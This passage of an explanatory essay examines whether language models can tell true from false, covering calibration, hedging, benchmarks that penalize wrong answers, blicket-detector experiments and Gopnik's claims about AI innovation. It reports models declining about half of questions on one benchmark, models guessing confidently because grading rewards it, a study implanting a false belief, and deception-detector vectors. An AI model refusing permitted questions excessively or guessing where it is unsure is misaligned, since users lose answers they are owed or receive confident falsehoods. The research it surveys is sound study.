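The typical person's estimate was off by 15.7 percentage points and ChatGPT's by 9.4, although ChatGPT's figure comes from only nine weeks of games. ChatGPT could have done this well just by learning how often the stronger team wins. Being more confident in the picks that turn out to be right is a separate skill, and ChatGPT's average estimate doesn't show whether it has it.

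Users rarely ask a model how confident it is, so it matters how often models express doubt unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64 percent were wrong, compared with 40 percent of the unhedged ones. Hedging was a weak predictor of errors, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

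The models did no better when the question was incomplete, for example because it was unclear whom or what it referred to. They attempted 471 answers to such questions and mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption in only 27 of them. More than half of the 471 answers were wrong.

The studies used different models and questions, so their scores are not strictly comparable. But unprompted wording scored 0.56 and semantic entropy scored 0.79, which suggests that models' output probabilities contain much more information about errors than readers get from the wording.

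### A fair coin and an unknown birthday

Yiu and colleagues are right that a single output probability does not distinguish epistemic uncertainty (from missing knowledge) from aleatoric uncertainty (from chance). A model should give about 0.5 both to a fair coin landing heads and to the claim that an obscure botanist was born in the first half of the year. A human forecaster who reports only "50 percent" also leaves out which kind of uncertainty the number reflects, so this limitation is not specific to language models.

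The two kinds of uncertainty differ in how the model should respond to new information. If it reads that the coin landed heads, it should still give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. But if it reads in an obituary that the botanist was born in March, it should become almost certain that a second obituary will also put her birthday in the first half of the year. The probability of two heads is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the probability that both obituaries give a date in the first half is close to 0.5. So probabilities for pairs of answers can separate the two kinds of uncertainty even when probabilities for single answers can't. A language model can supply the probabilities for pairs because it computes the probability of each new piece of text given what came before.

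Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, built a test on this idea. They take a text that the model is unsure how to continue, add one of the model's own suggested continuations, and repeat the original text. If the model lacks a fact, it should tend to treat the suggestion as new information and adopt it. If the text has many natural continuations, the model should remain unsure. The test worked to some extent, but probes worked better.

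To train the probes, Ahdritz and colleagues labeled examples of each kind of uncertainty by comparing a small model with a larger one, which stood in for the truth. When the small model was unsure of the next token but the large one was confident, they labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. For example, a better-informed model would be sure of the word after "Vänern is the largest lake in". When both were unsure, as they might be after "Vänern is", they labeled the uncertainty aleatoric.

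A linear probe on the small model's hidden states predicted these labels with an AUROC above 0.9. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on computer code. Because small and large models tend to be uncertain about the same tokens, the researchers also trained separate probes on tokens where the small model was about equally uncertain, so that the probes could not rely on the amount of uncertainty to predict the labels.

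The labels are imperfect because the large model also lacks facts, so some uncertainty labeled aleatoric is ignorance that both models share. The researchers also made the main task easier by leaving out borderline cases. Still, the experiment shows that a model's hidden states can separate the two kinds of uncertainty when its entropy doesn't. Yiu and colleagues are right about the number they mention, but their remark doesn't support a broader claim that models contain no such distinction.

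Practical methods of measuring a model's uncertainty still do not reliably distinguish ignorance from other causes of uncertainty. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), they work best when a question has one answer and ignorance is the only reason to be unsure. If several answers are valid, a well-informed model varies its answers, which looks like ignorance. If the question is ambiguous, the model often settles on one interpretation and appears certain.

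Researchers have tried to measure ambiguity separately. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) clarifies a question in several ways and measures how much the model's predictions differ across the versions. A large difference suggests that the wording caused the uncertainty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that accounting for ambiguity improves error prediction, even on unambiguous questions.

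*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models on simulated cases where the exact probabilities are known. The simulations cover companies that may default on their debts, papers that a journal may accept and AI systems that may be leaking secrets. In one case, the model reads a memo about a healthcare company, along with 25 other memos and their outcomes, and estimates the company's chance of default, which is 12.3 percent in the simulation.

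If p is the true probability and q the model's, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Lower scores are better. For the healthcare company, a model that answers 20 percent scores about 0.02, while one that answers 50 percent scores about 0.32. Among the 16 models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra had the best average score on journal decisions, and Sonnet 5.5 had the best on defaults and leaks.

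Each memo leaves out some of what determines the outcome, so some uncertainty can't be removed. Seeing only 25 examples adds uncertainty about the rule behind them, and the model's stated probability combines both kinds of uncertainty. When Dai and colleagues gave more examples to Jev, a model designed to make decisions, its estimates improved for journals and defaults but hardly changed for leaks.

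### Why a model might guess anyway

If a model's probabilities contain information about its errors, it could decline to answer more often than it does. Kalai and colleagues, whose theorems explain why a well-calibrated base model must make some errors, argue that models guess instead because of how developers grade them after pretraining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right.

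Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both can reliably answer 60 of the questions and have a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. A model that declines to answer the other 40 scores 60, while one that guesses scores 70 on average and ranks higher on the leaderboard, despite making about 30 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions could still favor an answer with some hallucinations. They propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. A right answer still earns one point and declining earns zero. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

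p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3). A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 percent sure loses 0.2. In the example above, the model that always guesses would drop from 70 points to −20, while the cautious one would keep its 60.

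This argument offers an alternative to Gopnik's explanation of confident errors, since a model that could tell its good answers from its bad ones would still guess if guessing scored better than declining. But it assumes, without showing, that models have this ability. If wrong answers were penalized, a model with no usable estimate of p, the probability that its answer is correct, would decline at random or decline everything. The important question is whether models that have a reason to decline do so on the questions they would get wrong.

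### Benchmarks that penalize errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this kind for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Models can't search the web, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. The main score is

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

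The benchmark deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50 percent. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer fully correctly. The rest of those questions are ones it answered partially or not at all.

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Scores have risen quickly since then. On an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model but ranked third on the index. Claude Fable 5.1 later took the lead in accuracy, though GPT-6 Astra scored one point higher on the index. Artificial Analysis now ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on both measures. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2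 Astra as second in accuracy.

The published scores also imply how many wrong answers each model gave:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% |

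Artificial Analysis has revised the benchmark since 2025, so comparisons over time are rough. But the table suggests that the best models improved mainly by learning more facts. Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus did, but when it can't give a correct answer, more than half the time it still gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model can tell true from false. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent, on the leaderboard that Fable 5.1 led, but it is a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question. A model that declined every question would have come fourth on the index in 2025.

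Leaving aside partly correct answers, 54 percent of the answers Claude 4.1 Opus gave were right. GPT-5 answered nearly nine questions in ten, and 44 percent of its answers were right. If Opus had declined questions at random, answering all of them would have given it a score of about 54 percent, far ahead of the most accurate models. More likely, it mainly declined questions it would have got wrong.

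*KGHaluBench* (2026) reports a similar example with smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each correctly described 38.8 percent of the people and things they were asked about. But Llama declined about 31 percent of the questions and hallucinated on 30 percent, while Gemma declined fewer than 3 percent and hallucinated on 59 percent. Either Llama tended to decline questions it would have gotten wrong, or it could have answered considerably more questions correctly than Gemma but declined many of them. Excessive caution is a problem on this benchmark, where GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all questions.

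Grading has begun to change since Kalai and colleagues complained about it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the latest version of AA-Omniscience is part of the company's main ranking of models. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for declining, but Artificial Analysis now runs the exam's multiple-choice questions with an option to decline.

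### Shameless guesses

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a popular version of the guessing argument. A student who doesn't know who negotiated a treaty could write "John Smith", in case the negotiator had America's most common name. Students rarely do this, because the tiny chance of a point isn't worth the embarrassment. Alexander says that AI systems feel no shame, and that training has rewarded them trillions of times for guessing. He objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes an ordinary strategy look like madness.

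Gopnik and her coauthors object to the word "hallucination" because they think it credits models with too much, whereas Alexander objects because he thinks it hides the fact that "the AI knows what it's doing". In his view, a model gives its best guess while knowing that the guess is probably wrong.

Pretraining does penalize wrong guesses, contrary to what Alexander writes, as readers pointed out in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. A model that puts too much probability on "Smith" is penalized more whenever the name is Jones. Pretraining therefore rewards accurate probabilities, and a guess gets presented as the answer when a program samples one token and prints it. The incentive Alexander describes fits right-or-wrong grading in post-training much better.

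Alexander argues that models know they are guessing. He says that when researchers observe a model while it hallucinates, they see features related to deception become active, so the model fails a lie detector test. He names no study, but the claim may come from work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that he described in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Road To Honest AI*. By his account, they asked a model to answer questions truthfully and then with a lie. They found a vector in its internal activity that separated the two cases and used it as a makeshift lie detector.

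Such a vector might represent something other than deception. When a model follows an instruction to lie, its answer is also false, improbable and unlike its normal responses. A detector trained on this contrast might react to any of these properties, and a hallucination shares at least the first. To find out which property the detector reacts to, researchers would need false statements that they know to be either honest mistakes or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can label this confidently.

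Studies of hallucination itself suggest other explanations. In Claude, hallucination often began when a familiar name suppressed the default refusal to answer, and Gao and colleagues linked the neurons that predict errors to over-compliance. Research therefore supports Alexander's claim that a model's internal activity often differs when it invents an answer, but not his description of that difference as deception. Alexander himself dropped his original title, "Lies, Not Hallucinations", for the good reason that a model writing "John Smith" has no better answer to conceal.

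An internal difference between true and false representations also isn't enough for knowing which is which. Another reader cites brain-imaging studies by Cabeza and colleagues (2001) and by Slotnick and Schacter (2004), in which true and false memories produced different brain activity even when people were equally willing to call them true.

Stronger support for Alexander comes from behavior. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, as it might if it were guessing, and P(True) shows that a model can often rate its bad guesses as bad when asked. However, the model gives this rating in a new prompt after completing its answer, and its ratings were poor without examples. This doesn't establish that the model takes the odds into account while it writes. Alexander's account also doesn't fit errors that a model repeats confidently every time. In Cheang and colleagues'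 tests of Llama, 84 percent of the errors involved no strong association and could well have been guesses, but the share was lower for famous people.

### Reliable statistics or a grasp of truth

Gopnik's supporters can accept all these results and still deny that they have anything to do with truth. Calibration alone is a weak achievement. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with no knowledge of a language can meet their definition of calibration by giving every string the same probability.

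The AUROC scores are harder to dismiss, because always giving the same answer scores only 0.5. Some may still reflect how difficult or obscure a question is. Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, and Wikipedia page views predicted some of Llama's errors nearly as well as its hidden states did. P(True) is better evidence on this point because it can rate a right and a wrong answer to the same question differently, even though the difficulty is the same.

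Skeptics can reply that the model is only rating how well an answer agrees with what people have written. Kadavath and colleagues come close to conceding this when they describe P(True) as a judgment "according to accepted truth in the wider world". But many people have the same kind of evidence for most of what they know. From reading alone, someone who has never been to Australia can be rightly confident that its capital is Canberra and rightly unsure of the population of Dubbo. If a model's confidence rises and falls with its accuracy across thousands of such questions, it is misleading to say that it doesn't distinguish true from false at all, even if statistics about text fully explain how it does so.

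The skeptics' reading is strongest when the training text consistently repeats a falsehood. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F usually kept its answer when challenged. If asked ten times, it would probably give ten similar answers, so its semantic entropy would be near zero. A grader that penalized errors would give it no reason to decline, because it would estimate that its answer was right.

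## What acting on the world adds

Someone could find the error by baking one cake at 450°F, but not by checking how confident the model is. Yiu and colleagues base much of their case on this difference between repeating what people have written and trying something out. They compared how well children and language models find substitutes for tools and work out how a machine operates.

### The teapot and the ruler

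In the tool task, participants have to reach a goal without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. They choose one of three objects: a ruler, which is closely associated with compasses but doesn't help; a round-bottomed teapot, which isn't associated with compasses but has a base they can trace around; or a stove, which is irrelevant. In a companion task with the same objects, participants choose the one that would "go best" with the compass, and the right answer is the ruler.

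The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven, who watched animations, as well as 30 adults and five models, which read descriptions. These were the percentages of correct choices:

| | Goes best with the tool | Does the tool's job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
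| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.87% |

Big Think's headline that young children "trounce" language models is fair for most of the models in the table, but GPT-4 was only 9.3 percentage points behind the children. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that the children were even further behind the adults, by 10.5 points, yet Yiu and colleagues did not conclude that children struggle with tool innovation. The published standard errors are 3.2 points for the children and 4.3 for GPT-4, so the standard error of the difference is roughly 5.3. The 9.3-point gap is too small to rule out chance by the usual standard.

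Text-davinci-003 scored 9 percent, well below the 33 percent expected from guessing, so it must have been consistently choosing other answers. It may have been answering the companion question about which object belongs with a compass.

The task measures whether a model uses its knowledge of shape and weight when word associations favor another answer. It doesn't directly measure whether the model can tell true from false. A model that picks the ruler has not asserted anything false about teapots, and it might correctly judge that a person can draw a circle by tracing a teapot. Scores on the task are therefore weak evidence about the no-discrimination claim, with low scores favoring it.

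Later models have closed the gap with adults on a similar task. Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, so that models could not have read the answers, and added a second misleading object to each. In one problem, the correct choice was a table tennis racket for digging a hole. A hundred adults chose correctly about 86 percent of the time. GPT-4o was 12 to 14 percentage points behind when it had to name an object immediately, but it reached 85 percent when the prompt told it to evaluate each object before choosing. In a second experiment with nine options, people and models both did worse, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored well above chance.

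Choosing an object is easier than working out how to use it. *CreativityBench* (2026) tested ten models on problems that also require identifying the useful part of an object and the physical mechanism. The models often chose a plausible object but got the part or the mechanism wrong. A similar mistake would be choosing the teapot but proposing to trace its handle.

### The blicket machine

The other task uses a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. The machine can follow a disjunctive rule, where any single blicket sets it off, or a conjunctive rule, where it takes several blickets together. Because the word and the machine are made up, nobody can solve the puzzle by remembering what people say about blickets.

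*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Gopnik and others, 2022) describes a virtual version. After a training phase, the children freely explored a new machine with three new objects. Yiu and colleagues report that even four-year-olds worked out which objects were blickets and used them to start the machine.

The researchers then gave ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA the children's observations as text, such as that the machine lit up with a blue and a red block on it, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models failed to infer the right kind of rule. In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), LaMDA scored between 0.44 and 1.12 on a test of disjunctive and conjunctive rules, compared with 3.42 on the easiest version of a puzzle about gears. Kosoy and her coauthors suggested that this kind of learning may require exploring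 the real world and can't come from language alone.

This task bears more directly on the no-discrimination claim than the tool task does. "The red one is a blicket" is true or false, and the answer depends on the machine, not on anything people have written, though some models did cite the Berkeley group's own published articles on blickets as the source of their answers. But a model could fail this task and still be very good at sorting familiar statements into true and false, just as a person who can't work out the machine can still know that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia.

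The comparison also gave the children an advantage, because they chose their own tests while the models only read the results. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik coauthored, measured how much choosing the tests helps adults. In the study, 102 adults explored a similar machine freely, while another 102 each watched one explorer's tests and results. When the rule was conjunctive, 69 percent of the explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45 percent of the observers. Some of the difference between children and models in the earlier study may therefore have come from the roles the researchers gave them.

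A third group of adults proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's. Only 12 percent of them identified the right objects under the conjunctive rule. Planning an experiment seems to help only if the planner sees its results.

Being able to act wasn't enough for machines to learn causal structure in 2023, either. Yiu and colleagues tested two reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by acting and receiving rewards. The algorithms struggled with the virtual machine even though they had trained on every possible type of rule for it.

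### Models that choose their own tests

Samiei and colleagues then let six language models run their own tests on a machine with four objects, two of which mattered. They measured what a learner gains from a test by counting the hypotheses that it rules out. If N hypotheses fit the evidence before the test and N′ fit it afterwards, the gain in bits is

log₂(N / N′)

Suppose the learner knows that exactly two of the objects A, B, C and D matter. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes 12 hypotheses. If A or B alone can start the machine, testing A leaves three hypotheses, for a gain of 2 bits, and testing B then leaves one. If the machine needs A and B together, it stays off in both tests, and seven hypotheses remain. Conjunctive rules therefore tend to take longer to find. The real participants didn't know how many objects mattered, so they started with 32 hypotheses.

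These are the shares of participants or runs that identified both the rule and the objects:

| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
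| DeepSeek-Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models generally did worse than the top humans on conjunctive rules. But they define the top humans as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and its successful runs on conjunctive rules took slightly fewer tests (10.4 on average, compared with 11.2). The sample is small, though, since the 24 runs covered only six pairs of objects, four times each.

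In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Alderete, Benthall and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard blicket problem they gave it, using only a description of the task. But the description named the two possible rules, which children in some earlier experiments had to discover for themselves.

Alderete and colleagues also made the machine change its rule without warning. At first it needed two particular objects together, but after three successes it responded only to a different object. The plain model saw at least one result after the change in 81 of 110 runs, and it gave the right answer in 79 of them. In 12 other runs it answered immediately after the third success, when it had no evidence that anything had changed. These results suggest that the plain model can revise its hypotheses when the rule changes, although the study's introduction says current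 AI agents lack that capacity.

The plain model did worse when the new rule was harder. When the machine needed three objects together after the change, the plain model was right in 80 percent of the runs where it had seen evidence of the change, compared with 100 percent for a version with extra software that Alderete and colleagues had built. Every version had difficulty when the machine responded to the right objects only 70 percent of the time.

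A model with access to reliable feedback also may not seek out the feedback it needs. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tests this with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to find it. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits. Trying 1, 2, 3 would be more informative. The rule is just that the numbers increase, so this triple fits too, which refutes the guess.

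Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven models similar puzzles, with up to 45 turns each. Without special instructions, success rates ranged from 6 percent for the smallest model to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often proposed triples contradicting their own guess tended to succeed more often. For the six models that reason at length before answering, prompts that encouraged such tests raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent. The feedback was equally truthful with and without these prompts, so the improvement came from choosing better tests.

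### Corrections from outside the text

Language models now get several kinds of correction that the phrase "trained only on text" leaves out. Whether these meet the Berkeley group's standard depends on what counts as the world. Yiu and colleagues make an exception for robots and some reinforcement learning systems. They also describe the two algorithms they tested on the virtual blicket detector as conceptually closer to children's truth-seeking than language models are. Since that detector is a program, a system can apparently come closer to their standard by experimenting on software.

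**Images.** A photograph records light from a scene, regardless of what anyone has written about it. If a model learns to match captions with photographs, training can penalize it for a description that the picture contradicts. Images therefore give the model evidence from outside text, but it can't move the objects or look behind them, and people choose which pictures it sees. Without action, this evidence falls short of the standard. Yiu and colleagues extended their conclusion to models trained on images, although they could not tell whether GPT-4 scored better because of images or human feedback. When Gjerde and colleagues replaced the words for the objects with pictures, GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell.

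**Answers that a program can check.** In one kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *REASONING GYM* (2025) provides puzzles for this purpose, including some about blickets. The model reads the results of several tests and predicts whether a new combination of objects will turn on the light, answering "on", "off" or "undetermined". In one example, a yellow metal sphere and a red metal cylinder turn on the light together, and no other test separates them. If the question were about the sphere alone, the right answer would be "undetermined".

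The checker would reject a wrong answer even if every website agreed with it, so in this part of training the penalty doesn't depend only on what somebody wrote. But the model acts only by giving answers, and the puzzle's designer has already determined the solution. Such training is closer to the Berkeley standard than pretraining is, but further from it than free exploration. It also complicates the blicket retests, because developers may have trained recent models on similar puzzles. Their success would then be partly due to practice, though practicing against a checker is not the same as imitating people.

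**Running code.** A model may expect a function to return a sorted list because the function's documentation says it does. If the model runs the function and gets an unsorted list, the result contradicts both the model's expectation and the documentation. The model can then revise the program and run it again. This is the same cycle of action, observation and revision as in the blicket task, so it meets the standard if the virtual detector does. The model directly learns only how the software behaves, unless the program controls an instrument or a robot.

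A search engine can correct a model's errors by supplying a newer or more reliable document, which helps with facts that have changed since training. But the document is more testimony, so search improves transmission without adding experiment, and by the Berkeley standard it adds very little. It may still be the most useful addition for ordinary hallucinations, because it can find the one obituary that names the botanist's birthplace.

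A child who discovers how a machine works can still know it the next day, but the corrections a language model gets from code and search usually last only while the text of the exchange remains available to it. They don't change the model's parameters unless developers use the results in later training.

### Whether a new proof is an innovation

Yiu and colleagues claim that language models transmit knowledge but don't innovate. In their terms, imitation generalizes within what people already know, while innovation produces new knowledge or skills through contact with a changing world.

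The economist Tyler Cowen challenged this view in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025. He pointed out that reasoning models could prove some theorems. Gopnik replied that these models find statistical patterns in the steps people have used to solve problems and reproduce them in other contexts.

Cowen also said that AI systems were making scientific discoveries, often minor ones, that had not been on the internet before. If no text contains a proof, a system that produces it can't have copied it. Gopnik could still describe such a proof as a new combination of known steps. But mathematicians also build proofs largely from known techniques, and nobody says they merely transmit those techniques. To make her description testable, she would have to specify in advance how far a proof must depart from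 earlier work to count as new.

The 2023 paper makes this problem worse. Yiu and colleagues propose that if a model trained only on the statistics of language acquires an ability, this suggests that people could acquire it through imitation. This is a sensible way to find out how much text can teach, but if we also use it to decide whether models innovate, no model can succeed. If a model passed the tool task, we would only conclude that choosing the teapot requires no innovation. The proposal also doesn't cover models trained against a checker, since their abilities may not come from text alone.

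A model can also test its formal proofs with a proof checker, a program that verifies whether every step follows from axioms and earlier results. The checker rejects an invalid step even if every mathematician believes it. A model that uses the rejection to repair its proof is correcting itself against a standard that doesn't depend on the model or its training text.

Using a proof checker probably isn't contact with the world in Gopnik's sense. She and her coauthors describe an external world that changes and that people know through perception and action, whereas a theorem doesn't change and a checker perceives nothing. A checker also can't determine whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, or whether an equation describes a real bridge. But if seeking truth requires contact with the physical world, a mathematician working at a desk isn't seeking truth either.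 It makes more sense to say that a checker lets a model separate valid proofs from invalid ones, and that judging claims about bridges requires other evidence.

Gopnik's public position has changed little. She told Cowen that she would be impressed if models were "designing experiments" that revealed something new about the world. Cowen answered that they already did this in biology, but she went back to how they reason. She still thought that reasoning models hallucinate because their objective isn't truth, and that training on human feedback rewards them for producing something people will like. Her account leaves out training on answers that a program can check.

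At a talk that the John Templeton Foundation supported and reported on, Gopnik said that four-year-olds are incredibly good at thinking of something new, grown-ups are "not so good" and large models are "terrible". Asked what would change her mind, she described a system that explored the external world by itself and changed what it thought as a result. She also compared AI to the folktale of stone soup, in which travelers claim to make soup from stones while the villagers supply all the food. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026), published in July, uses the same folktale, along with stories about a golem and a digital child, to explain what AI still can't do.

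The best models are no longer "terrible" at the blicket task, as her own paper with Samiei confirms. GPT-5 chose its own tests and usually reached the right answer. This does not fully meet her condition, because the machine was simulated and the researchers had told GPT-5 what to investigate.

Her condition is a reasonable test of whether a system can make discoveries as a child does, but not of whether it can avoid ordinary hallucinations, such as getting Marie Curie's birthplace wrong. Even a two-year-old who explores everything within reach has to learn that kind of fact from other people.
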